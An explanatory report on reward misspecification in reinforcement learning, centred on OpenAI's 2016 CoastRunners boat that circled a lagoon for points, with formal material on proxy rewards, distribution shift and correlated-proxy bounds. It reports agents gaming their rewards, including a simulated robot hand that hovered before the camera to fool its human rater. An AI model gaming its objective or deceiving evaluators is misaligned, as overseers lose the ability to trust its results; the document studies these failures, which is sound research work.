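# Rewards that pass testing and fail in deployment, and the Coast Runners boat race

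## Proxy rewards, development sets and deployment sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. A person writes the rule that produces the score, or trains a model to produce it, and checks the rule in whatever situations are available. Some rules pass these checks but fail in use, when the agent scores well while doing something its designer didn't want. The usual example is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016, which circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this problem reward misspecification, reward hacking or specification gaming, but they don't always use these terms in the same way.

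### States, actions and rewards

At any moment, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some *state*, which includes its position, how full its bin is and where the dust lies. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward or opening the bin. The state then changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number, such as one point for each gram of dust that enters the bin. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, and learning means adjusting the policy until the expected return is as high as the algorithm can get it. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps after the first by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

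A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls everything except the reward a world model, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) calls it an environment. Separating the reward is useful because it has a different origin from the rest. How dust moves depends on the flat, but only a person can decide what counts as a good job, and the mathematics of decision processes doesn't help with that decision.

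### Why designers settle for a proxy

The *true reward* is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the designer intends, and the *proxy reward* is the one the agent receives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to specify exactly, which few people dispute. Good driving, for instance, requires balancing safety, efficiency, comfort and the law. In their simplified driving task, He and Dragan reduce this to a weighted sum of six quantities, including speed, steering effort and distance to other cars. They also wrote seven separate checks for bad driving, such as collisions and leaving the road, but concede that tailgating would pass all of them.

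Even a goal that can be stated exactly can be hard to learn from. Suppose a robot earns one point when the whole flat is spotless and zero otherwise. If it starts out moving at random, it will practically never earn that point, so it has nothing to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the trade-off. A well-aligned reward can be too sparse for efficient learning, but the hints that designers add to speed learning up can lead the agent to pursue something else.

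Designers also build their own theories of how to reach the goal into the reward. For example, they may reward a robot for collecting dust in its bin, which is only a means to a clean floor. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple example in which even slightly conflating means and ends leads to very poor results on the true reward. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

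*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy reward and the true reward that can change which behaviour is best. Doubling every reward is not misspecification, because the best policy stays the same.

### The design loop

Textbook problems come with a reward already specified. In practice, as He and Dragan describe it, a designer picks a few representative environments, writes a reward that produces good behaviour in them, and keeps testing. Eventually the designer finds a new environment where an agent optimising that reward misbehaves, adds it to the collection, revises the reward and continues testing. Ideally, the revisions end before release, but for many systems they never end. A self-driving car, for example, meets a road layout or traffic situation that nobody foresaw, and the engineer has to revise the reward again.

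He and Dragan write M_devel for the environments available during development and M_deploy for those the agent will meet in use, which the designer cannot see in advance. Their M_devel is a large pool, perhaps several million miles of recorded driving, and the designer only ever tests on part of it. From here on, the *development set* means only what the designer actually tuned and tested on, and it includes behaviours as well as environments. The *deployment set* means the environments and behaviours that the agent meets once the reward goes into use.

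Language models now do much of the work in this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, applied to training a simulated robot arm to press a button. The model wrote eight candidate rewards. All eight passed an initial screening, and each was then used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button 89% of the time, and the worst never pressed it. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model feedback for another revision.

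Designing a reward through repeated rounds of testing works if the test is a good one, but the test is often itself a proxy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports an example from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. On walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's researchers watched the policies and judged all 9 unnatural. Two raters is not many, and both had a stake in the work. However, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much. This shows, without relying on the raters' judgment, that the benchmark's reward is a poor check on walking or crawling.

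### Three ways for deployment to differ

This failure occurs when the proxy reward agrees with the true reward on the development set but disagrees with it on the deployment set, so that an agent maximising the proxy behaves badly while scoring well. The reward formula can be the same in both sets, with only the situations in which the agent applies it changing.

*Environment shift* means that deployment contains environments the development set did not.

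Engineers tune a robot's dust reward in flats without plants. A customer has a potted fern, and the robot empties the pot because soil registers as dust.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who trains a terrain classifier on grass and dirt and bases her robot's reward on its output. The robot then comes across lava. The classifier has no category for lava, so its output there is meaningless, the reward computed from it is arbitrary, and the robot may well drive in. Environments that cause failures don't have to look difficult. In He and Dragan's simulator, a rather empty road with two other cars was enough to produce a crash.

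*Behaviour shift* means that the environment is the same, but the optimised agent reaches situations that were rare in the behaviour used for testing.

Engineers check the dust reward on recordings of people vacuuming one flat, where more dust in the bin always meant a cleaner floor. In the same flat, the trained robot tips out its bin and sucks the dust up again.

The dust-ejecting vacuum cleaner is an old textbook example. In a made-up case where the flat holds 200 grams of dust and each gram collected earns one point, normal cleaning earns 200 points in total. Tipping out and recollecting 50 grams every minute earns 3,000 points an hour until the battery runs out. The people in the recordings never did this, so the engineers could not have discovered the problem from the recordings, however many they watched.

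*Learner shift* means that a reward tuned with one learning algorithm or model goes to work with another, often a more capable one.

Engineers tune a cleaning robot's dust reward with a weak algorithm that never finds the bin release, and the robot cleans well. They then keep the same reward but switch to a stronger algorithm, and the new robot finds the release.

Learner shift usually causes harm through behaviour shift, because the stronger algorithm reaches situations the weaker one never did. It still deserves a separate name. The engineers here tested a real, trained robot in the right flat, so a team that guards only against unfamiliar flats and unrepresentative recordings would see no reason to test again.

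Some writers use the word "shift" more strictly than this report does. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) use "distributional shift" only when one of the mechanisms generating the interaction changes, such as how states follow one another or how sensors report them. They exclude differences in the data that arise only because the policy has learned something. By their definition, the fern is a distributional shift but the tipped-out bin is not. Other researchers apply the term to a mismatch between the states a learned policy visits and those in its training data, which is much closer to behaviour shift.

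The term "reward hacking" is similarly used in different senses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, following earlier work, call the lava case a negative side effect and reserve "reward hacking" for cases like the vacuum cleaner and the boat. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the term for any agent that performs well on the proxy and poorly on the true reward. The broader sense is more useful here because it covers all three kinds of shift.

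People defend a proxy by pointing out that it correlates with what they want, but this claim is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution, meaning the mix of situations and behaviours over which the correlation holds. Dust collected and floor cleanliness correlate very well over recordings of people vacuuming, but not over the behaviour of a robot that has found the bin release and can dump dust to collect it again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed a similar failure in a grid world. Two sensors that agreed on the training map disagreed on the test map, where some cells read as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that followed the written reward literally went to those cells. The formal definition later in this report makes the distribution explicit.

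### When the reward is right and the agent is wrong

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure that looks much the same in an agent's behaviour. The written reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something else that happened to coincide with it during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses this alongside "goal misspecification", its term for giving a system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal.

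The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. In the test levels, they placed it randomly. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

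The agent sometimes hit the coin anyway, so its success rate alone is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small gap could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

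The two failures differ in how the bad behaviour scores on the reward as written. The CoinRun agent scores low because it earns zero on a level in which it misses the coin. The vacuum cleaner that tips out its bin scores very high, as did the boat. Low reward is part of Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a common usage in which undesired behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it earns high reward on the function used in training.

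The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. This works because the written reward is also right in those levels, so running to the wall earns nothing there. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about when such levels are too rare to rule out the wrong goal. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume it stops within ε of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the levels that separate the two goals make up at most a fraction ε of training, training can still accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Their remedy is to train on levels chosen to maximise *regret*, the reward an agent loses by following its policy instead of the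 best one, because those are the levels where pursuing the wrong goal loses the most reward.

This approach assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may not be. For example, adding a thousand flats with ferns to the vacuum cleaner's training set without changing the dust reward would make the robot better at emptying flowerpots.

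The high-or-low test has limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur in the same system, when an agent is trained on an imperfect reward and also generalises badly from it. And a finished policy often runs without a reward function, so someone has to score its behaviour afterwards to apply the test.

The lava robot is hard to classify because there was no lava in its training, so nothing in training rewarded the wrong thing. A definition that limits misspecification to bad feedback on the actual training data would exclude this failure. The high-or-low test counts it as misspecification, because Alice's robot plans its route using the written reward after it arrives in the new terrain, and that reward favours driving through the lava. The CoinRun agent did no such planning, and its policy was already fixed when the coin moved.

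## The Coast Runners boat race: what was reported and what it shows

Almost everything we know about the boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short blog post with a video, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, dated 21 December 2016. It's an anecdote with one number in it, and other writers have since relied on it heavily.

### What OpenAI reported

CoastRunners is a web game in which boats race round a course. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it used the score as the agent's reward and included the game in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems' performance on racing games.

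The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still averaged 20 percent more points than human players. OpenAI adds that the loop earned more points than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

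The software helps explain the choice of reward. The agent played through Universe, a platform OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that an agent saw only the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. Games store their success criteria in too many different ways for OpenAI to read them from memory, but many games show a score, so OpenAI built a neural network that read the digits off the screen and passed the number to the agent. Of the 1,000 Flash games (small browser games) in the first release, 100 had a reward. CoastRunners presumably got its reward the same way. A researcher who wanted to reward the boat for progress would have needed another way to tell where it was.

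OpenAI didn't publish its algorithm settings, the number of training runs or any data. So nearly every run could have ended up in the lagoon, or somebody could have picked out one unusual run to film. OpenAI also didn't report how many people took part in the comparison with human players, how good they were or how long they played. The claim that no normal run of the course could match the loop's score is hard to check too, because scores from some human players don't establish what the best possible racer would get.

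Problems with Universe are another reason not to rely on the 20 percent figure. When OpenAI launched a successor to the platform in *Retro Contest* (2018), it conceded that it hadn't been able to get good results from Universe. The environments ran only in real time, and detecting the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. A misread score could shift an average by a few points, but it couldn't make the video show a boat going round in circles.

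Clark retold the story nine years later in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In this version, the boat heads for the centre of the course, drives through a single high-score barrel, bounces off some walls and sets itself on fire so that it can hit the barrel again. In the 2016 post, there are three targets, and the fires are accidents that don't stop the agent from scoring well. The earlier account is more reliable, since Clark and Amodei wrote it while they were working with the agent. The difference matters a little, because a boat that burns itself on purpose sounds much more sinister than one whose reward is unaffected by fire. Clark also recalls that Amodei said "I love this boat" at the time and thought it explained the safety problem.

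### Why circling beats finishing

OpenAI didn't publish the game's point values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the targets along the course are worth 400 points in total and a boat can collect each one only once. A loop in the lagoon earns 30 points in 6 seconds, or 5 points a second. The looping boat reaches 400 points after 80 seconds and 480 after 96 seconds, which is 20 percent more than a boat that collects every target on the course. After ten minutes it has 3,000.

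The lead grows for as long as the game runs. OpenAI reported a lead of only 20 percent, so presumably something, perhaps a time limit, ended each run before the lead got very large.

The agent's discount factor matters as well. Suppose the course takes 60 seconds and its 400 points are spread evenly along it. While the race lasts, it pays about 6.7 points a second, which is better than the lagoon, but then it stops paying. If γ is the discount per second, the two returns are

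racing: 6.7 × (1 − γ^60) / (1 − γ)

circling forever: 5 / (1 − γ)

These are equal when γ^60 = 1/4, which makes γ about 0.977. The agent does better by racing below that value and by circling above it. The reward is equally wrong in both cases, but the unpublished discount factor could determine whether anyone noticed.

The layout of the targets could have hidden the problem too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) raises the question of whether the agent would still have gone in circles with slightly different targets or no lagoon. In the invented game, suppose the targets take twice as long to come back. The loop then pays 2.5 points a second and needs 160 seconds to overtake the course. If the game ends after two minutes, finishing is better, and a team that tested this version would conclude that score is a perfectly good reward for boat racing. (*AI Finds A Way* also places CoastRunners in the Arcade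 Learning Environment, which is wrong. That is a collection of Atari 2600 games.)

### Bonuses that cancel round a loop

Researchers call the hints that designers add to speed up learning *reward shaping*. Circling is an old problem with reward shaping. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, mention an earlier bicycle-riding agent that earned more reward by riding in circles as fast as possible than by reaching its destination.

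There is a known way to design bonuses so that this can't happen. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, suggest that one way to understand the boat race is that its reward isn't "potential shaped", a condition they take from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how far along the course the boat is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

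γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take the case without discounting first, where γ = 1. The bonus is just the change in potential. If one buoy has a potential of 100 and the next has 200, a boat earns 100 for going from the first to the second and loses 100 for going back. Over a longer trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the bonuses add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

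Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. On a loop, the first and last states are the same, so the total is zero no matter how many times the boat goes round.

With discounting, a single loop doesn't come to exactly zero, but the conclusion holds. The discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, the first term shrinks towards nothing, provided the potentials are bounded, and −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent started. Since it is the same for every policy, adding it to the return can't change which policy is best. (If the game can end, the designer also has to give every final state a potential of zero, or the first term comes back.)

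The targets in CoastRunners break this rule because the game awards points for each hit and never takes them back. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and a potential-based bonus sets Φ to 10 times the number of targets currently down. The boat would then gain 10 points for hitting a target and lose 10 when it popped up again, so circling the lagoon would earn nothing overall.

Making the bonuses potential-based wouldn't have been enough, though. The theorem shows that such bonuses preserve the best policy for a separate underlying reward, and OpenAI didn't mention any reward besides the score. With potential-based bonuses alone, racing and circling would earn the same total reward, so the designer would still have to add a reward for finishing.

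Even a reward for progress can have loopholes. In the 2018 contest, which used levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, OpenAI found that a trained agent could slip through a level's walls to move right and get a higher score. The agent did get further through the level, but by a route the level's designers had not intended.

### A copy on a grid

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a boat race as one of a set of small test environments. It takes place on a five-by-five grid, with a wall in the middle and a square track around it. The track has four arrow tiles, all pointing clockwise, and a plain tile at each corner. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The designers want the boat to complete laps as fast as possible. They measure this with a second score, hidden from the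 agent, that counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

The loophole is to step onto an arrow tile, step back off it, and repeat. A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Eight steps back and forth also enter an arrow tile four times, so they earn the same 4 points. Both behaviours produce the same sequence of rewards, +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, which adds up to 50 points over an episode, so their returns are equal under any discount factor. On the hidden score, the boat that follows the course completes twelve and a half laps, while the boat that goes back and forth completes none.

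In CoastRunners the loop earned more reward than the race, whereas on the grid it earns exactly the same. Leike and colleagues themselves ask how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth isn't an equally valid way to earn the reward. The agent can't work this out from the reward alone.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, on each of their environments for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. With some tuning, both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well. Neither did well on the hidden score in the environments where it differs from the visible reward. They expected this, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with a wrong reward.

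*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) more recently used the same environment for a different experiment, which started from ten well-behaved boats. The researchers had to train these boats on the true return, because an agent trained only on the proxy discovers the exploit by itself. This is informative because they weren't trying to demonstrate the problem. They used another algorithm, PPO, and episodes of 200 steps. The proxy rewards both behaviours equally, so agents probably learn to go back and forth because it is easier. It takes the right move in two cells, while a lap takes the right move in eight. The researchers also had to choose the discount factor with some care before their agents learned the lap at all.

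Anyone can download and run the grid version, which makes up for some of what OpenAI left out. But Leike and colleagues put the loophole there deliberately, so we can't learn from it how often a reward written in good faith has one.

### What later writers made of it

People have used the boat to illustrate several different theories of what goes wrong, and some fit better than others.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, present the boat race as a case of bad reward shaping. They say the goal was to finish quickly, and the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the best policy. The mathematics is right, but the description suggests that the points supplemented a reward for finishing, whereas in OpenAI's account the points were the reward. They were already part of the game, whose makers wanted to entertain people,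 not help an agent learn.

Krakovna and colleagues also argue that if a game is meant to test learning algorithms, an agent that finds a clever exploit is a good sign, because it has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. The exploit becomes a fault only when someone wants the intended task done. OpenAI's benchmark mixed these two purposes, since it was meant to measure learning algorithms specifically on racing. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have ranked the boat in the lagoon above the human racers.

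Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the boat to motivate their proposal that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of the goal. They say that winning and points can be correlated when the designer chooses the reward, but that test environments might contain loopholes for earning points without winning. This is reasonable as a general model, but it doesn't fit CoastRunners, where the loophole was a lagoon in the same game that the agent trained on. OpenAI also never reported a correlation between points and winning, only that it had assumed one.

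*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to a contract with an employee. An ideal contract would specify the payment for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Culture and law fill such gaps between people with unwritten terms, whereas the boat had only the reward as written.

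Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match reasons that contracts are incomplete to reasons that rewards go wrong. Designers can't think of every contingency, or they decide thinking of more isn't worth the effort. Sometimes they know what they want but can't turn it into a reward that a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

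The flaw in the reward was probably avoidable here. A researcher who had watched the targets reappear could have spotted it in a minute, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some misalignment is just bad drafting. But Universe gave its designers little besides a score, so writing a better reward would have taken real effort for one game among hundreds. That looks like their second reason, a decision (perhaps not even a conscious one) that more care would take too much effort. The boat race is therefore a good example of an incomplete contract, though not of one that was impossible to complete.

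Clark goes furthest, and says there is no difference between the boat and a language model that optimises some confusing reward correlated with being helpful. Both do optimise a reward that is correlated with the intended goal but isn't the same as it. But a game score is a fixed rule that anyone can inspect, while a reward for helpfulness usually comes from a model trained on people's judgements, and we can't learn how such a reward model fails from the boat race alone.

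### Was this a failure in deployment?

The CoastRunners case was arguably not a deployment failure. OpenAI trained and measured the agent in the same game, no customer relied on it, and the researchers found the problem by looking at what their own system was doing. One could reasonably say that the reward failed in testing. In 2018 OpenAI described testing algorithms in the environment where they were trained as typical of the field.

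The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes the boat race in an entry titled *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*. The entry gives mixed evidence on whether the boat's reward failed in deployment. It classes the problem as one of "specification" rather than "robustness", the category for failures caused by features of the environment or changes in it, but it gives the timing as "post-deployment". The timing label is weak evidence, because a machine assigned it and the entry names OpenAI as both the system's deployer and the party it harmed.

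The argument for calling the boat race a deployment failure focuses on the reward rather than the agent. OpenAI's assumption that score reflects finishing probably came from how people play. Players who are trying to win follow the course and hit targets along the way, so among them a higher score probably goes with better racing. The trained agent played in a way these players don't, which is behaviour shift. This fits the formal approach of comparing proxy and true reward under a base policy such as human play.

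Other games may have encouraged the assumption as well. In *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, Clark describes an agent that learned Neon Racer, another web game, through Universe. It learned to use the boost and to gain points by hitting red cars and avoiding purple ones. It matched the scores of a talented human player, then reached top scores with more training. The Universe announcement also reported that reinforcement learning worked on several racing games. If the team concluded from these results that the on-screen score is generally a good reward for racing games, that rule failed in a new environment, CoastRunners. This is speculative, because OpenAI didn't say which games came first. Clark's evidence that the Neon Racer agent played well is also partly its score, and the reliability of score as a measure of good play is what is in question.

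A weakness of both versions is that nobody reported testing the assumption that points reflected success in the race. Universe could record people playing through the same interface as the agent, so OpenAI could have compared points with finishing positions over a set of human games. If OpenAI didn't make this comparison, the development set was practically empty, and the boat shows what happens when someone adopts a reward because it looks sensible.

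I would therefore count the boat race as behaviour shift, but only between the play the designers had in mind and the play training produced. It is solid evidence that a sensible-looking reward can favour absurd behaviour in an unchanged environment. It is much weaker evidence about rewards that have passed a serious check, though people often use it that way.

### The remedies proposed in 2016

Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI proposed three lines of research. The first was learning from demonstrations, in which an agent imitates people instead of maximising a written reward. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so an agent that copied them would try to finish too.

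The effect of demonstrations depends on how training uses them. OpenAI was using them in Universe, but mainly as a head start. The agent first copied recorded human play, then switched to reinforcement learning on the game's reward. A boat trained this way would begin by racing, but the lagoon would still yield more reward, and further training could lead the boat there. Imitation removes the incentive to go there only if it replaces the game's reward. But training then does little to make the agent better than the people it copies, which can be a serious drawback. OpenAI reported that its agent scored +17 on a sped-up version of Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, while human players scored only −11.

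The second proposal was human feedback, in which people rate the agent's episodes or share control with it. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. That's plausible, since anyone who watches the video can see the problem, but the post reports no experiment testing it. Human feedback also depends on the person seeing what the agent is actually doing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

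The third was transfer learning: training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward for a new one. Most racing games are about finishing, so the inferred reward might favour finishing in CoastRunners, whatever its points system. OpenAI noted that an agent might also learn from many racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, and wrongly conclude that it matters little in a setting where the stakes are higher. This is environment shift again, except that the system inferred the faulty reward itself.

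OpenAI also worried that a neural network used to infer the reward might have adversarial examples, which are unusual inputs that make it give badly wrong outputs. The inferred reward could then be very high in situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and an agent that maximises it would have a reason to seek those situations out.

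## Theory: why a correlation on one distribution does not carry over to another

People usually defend a proxy reward by saying that it correlates with the goal. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this defence into a definition that specifies the distribution. They argue that a designer pictures some ordinary behaviour and chooses a reward that captures the goal for that behaviour. For example, a designer who pictures normal traffic might reward average speed as a proxy for short journeys. They call the ordinary behaviour the *base policy* and measure the correlation only over the situations it produces.

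### Correlation under a base policy

The definition depends on how often a policy gets into each situation. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π gives each pair of a state s and an action a the number

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γ^t over all steps t at which the agent is in s and takes a

The factor 1 − γ makes these numbers add up to 1, so they work like shares of the agent's time, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is the sum of each pair's reward times its share, which equals the policy's expected return times 1 − γ.

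Write P for the proxy reward and T for the true reward. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if

r = E_base[ (P − mean of P) / (SD of P) × (T − mean of T) / (SD of T) ]

and r is above zero. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, where SD is the standard deviation and E_base is an average over the base policy's occupancy measure. The means and standard deviations come from the base policy too. A pair that the base policy never reaches therefore has no effect on r, however badly the two rewards disagree there.

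*Reward hacking*, in this formal sense, happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive r excludes trivial cases, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. An agent trained on that reward would do terribly, but nobody would call it a proxy. The base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, is a natural threshold because a designer whose optimised agent does worse would have been better off not optimising.

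Because of the threshold, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans half as well as a skilled human counts as hacking if the base policy is that human, but as a success if the base policy is a robot that drives about at random.

### How far the true reward can fall

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem limits the damage. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

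true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

The designer can see the proxy gain, since the agent is maximising it. 1 − r² is the part of the proxy's variance that the true reward doesn't account for, so it is zero for a perfect correlation. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. To calculate it, take each pair the new policy visits, divide its share under the new policy by its share under the base policy, average these ratios over the new policy's steps, and subtract 1. A policy that behaves exactly like the base policy has a χ² of 0. One that spends all its time on something the base policy did a tenth of the time has a χ² of 9.

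The theorem requires that the new policy visits only pairs that the base policy also visits. Otherwise, one of the ratios in χ² has a zero denominator, and the theorem gives no guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes the same point by looking for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. It finds that this reward can be arbitrarily bad on pairs the base policy never visits.

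The proof uses the leftover P − rT, where P and T are the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Under that policy, the leftover has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r². When the agent changes policy, the mean of the leftover changes by the sum, over all pairs, of the leftover times the change in that pair's share. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, this change is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). The change equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, so rearranging gives the theorem.

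Laidlaw and colleagues state the result for a single environment, which makes it a theorem about behaviour shift. But the proof uses only two distributions over state-action pairs, so it would also work if the second came from a new environment, as long as each pair kept the same proxy and true reward. In practice, this condition seldom holds under environment shift. A flat with a potted fern, for example, contains states that the engineers' flat didn't.

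### A worked example

Take an invented boat game in which the agent can choose freely among three kinds of step.

| Kind of step | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Drifting | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Looping | 1% | 1.5 | −1 |

Under the base policy, the mean proxy reward is 0.51 and the mean true reward is 0.485. The standard deviations are about 0.507 and 0.519, and the correlation r is about 0.88, which most people would consider good.

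Now train an agent on the proxy. The best it can do is loop all the time, which raises its mean proxy reward from 0.51 to 1.5 and drops its mean true reward from 0.485 to −1. In standard deviations, the proxy has gone up by 1.95 and the true reward has gone down by 2.86. Looping took up 1 percent of the base policy's time and takes up all of the agent's, so χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The theorem then gives

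true gain ≥ (1/0.88) × (1.95 − √(0.22 × 99)) ≈ −3.08

The theorem allows a fall of 3.08 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 2.86, so here the bound isn't especially pessimistic. Liu and colleagues prove a tighter version:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

On these numbers it gives −2.86, which equals the actual fall. Given the shares and proxy rewards in the table, only two true reward functions have this mean, standard deviation and correlation. The table uses the one that is worse for an agent that loops. Under the other, each looping step is worth about 3.8, so the correlation doesn't determine whether looping is very bad or very good.

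The theorem can also guarantee an improvement in true reward. Suppose a weaker learning algorithm never discovers looping and races all the time. Its proxy gain is 0.97, and because the base policy already raced about half the time, χ² is only 1.02. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.56, and the actual gain is 0.99. A team could tune its reward with this learner, see excellent results, and then switch to a stronger one that finds the loop. In this example of learner shift, the reward and the correlation of 0.88 stay the same while the learner changes.

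Changing the base policy changes the correlation, even though the two rewards stay the same. In this table, the base policy splits its remaining time equally between racing and drifting, and the last column shows the fall for an agent that only loops.

| Looping under the base policy | r | χ² | Fall the theorem allows | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of steps | −0.33 | 2 | Not a proxy | 1.22 |
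| 1% of steps | 0.88 | 99 | 3.08 | 2.86 |
| 0.1% of steps | 0.99 | 999 | 3.01 | 2.99 |
| Never | 1 | Infinite | No limit | 3.00 |

As looping becomes rarer, the correlation improves, but the damage from looping rises from 1.22 to 3 standard deviations. In the last row, the correlation is perfect and the theorem no longer applies. A designer who looked only at r would be most confident in the reward in this last case, where the data contain no information about looping.

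### Limits of the guarantee

To use the bound, a designer needs to know r, which depends on the unknown true reward. The designer can estimate r by having people rate a random sample of the base policy's steps, but the sample may miss the looping. In the example with 1 percent looping, a sample of 100 steps contains no looping with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and the estimated correlation would then be perfect. If looping makes up 0.1 percent of steps, a sample of 1,000 has about the same chance of missing it.

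Worse proxies do not guarantee larger gains, even though the factor 1/r grows as the correlation r weakens. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². This multiplier shrinks as the correlation weakens, from about 0.6 when r is 0.88 to about 0.1 when r is 0.2.

Even when the correlation is high, the bound can be useless. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward, but the bound is zero or negative for every policy it covers. For every r, they also construct an environment in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible true reward. A designer can't tell from the correlation alone which kind of environment they have.

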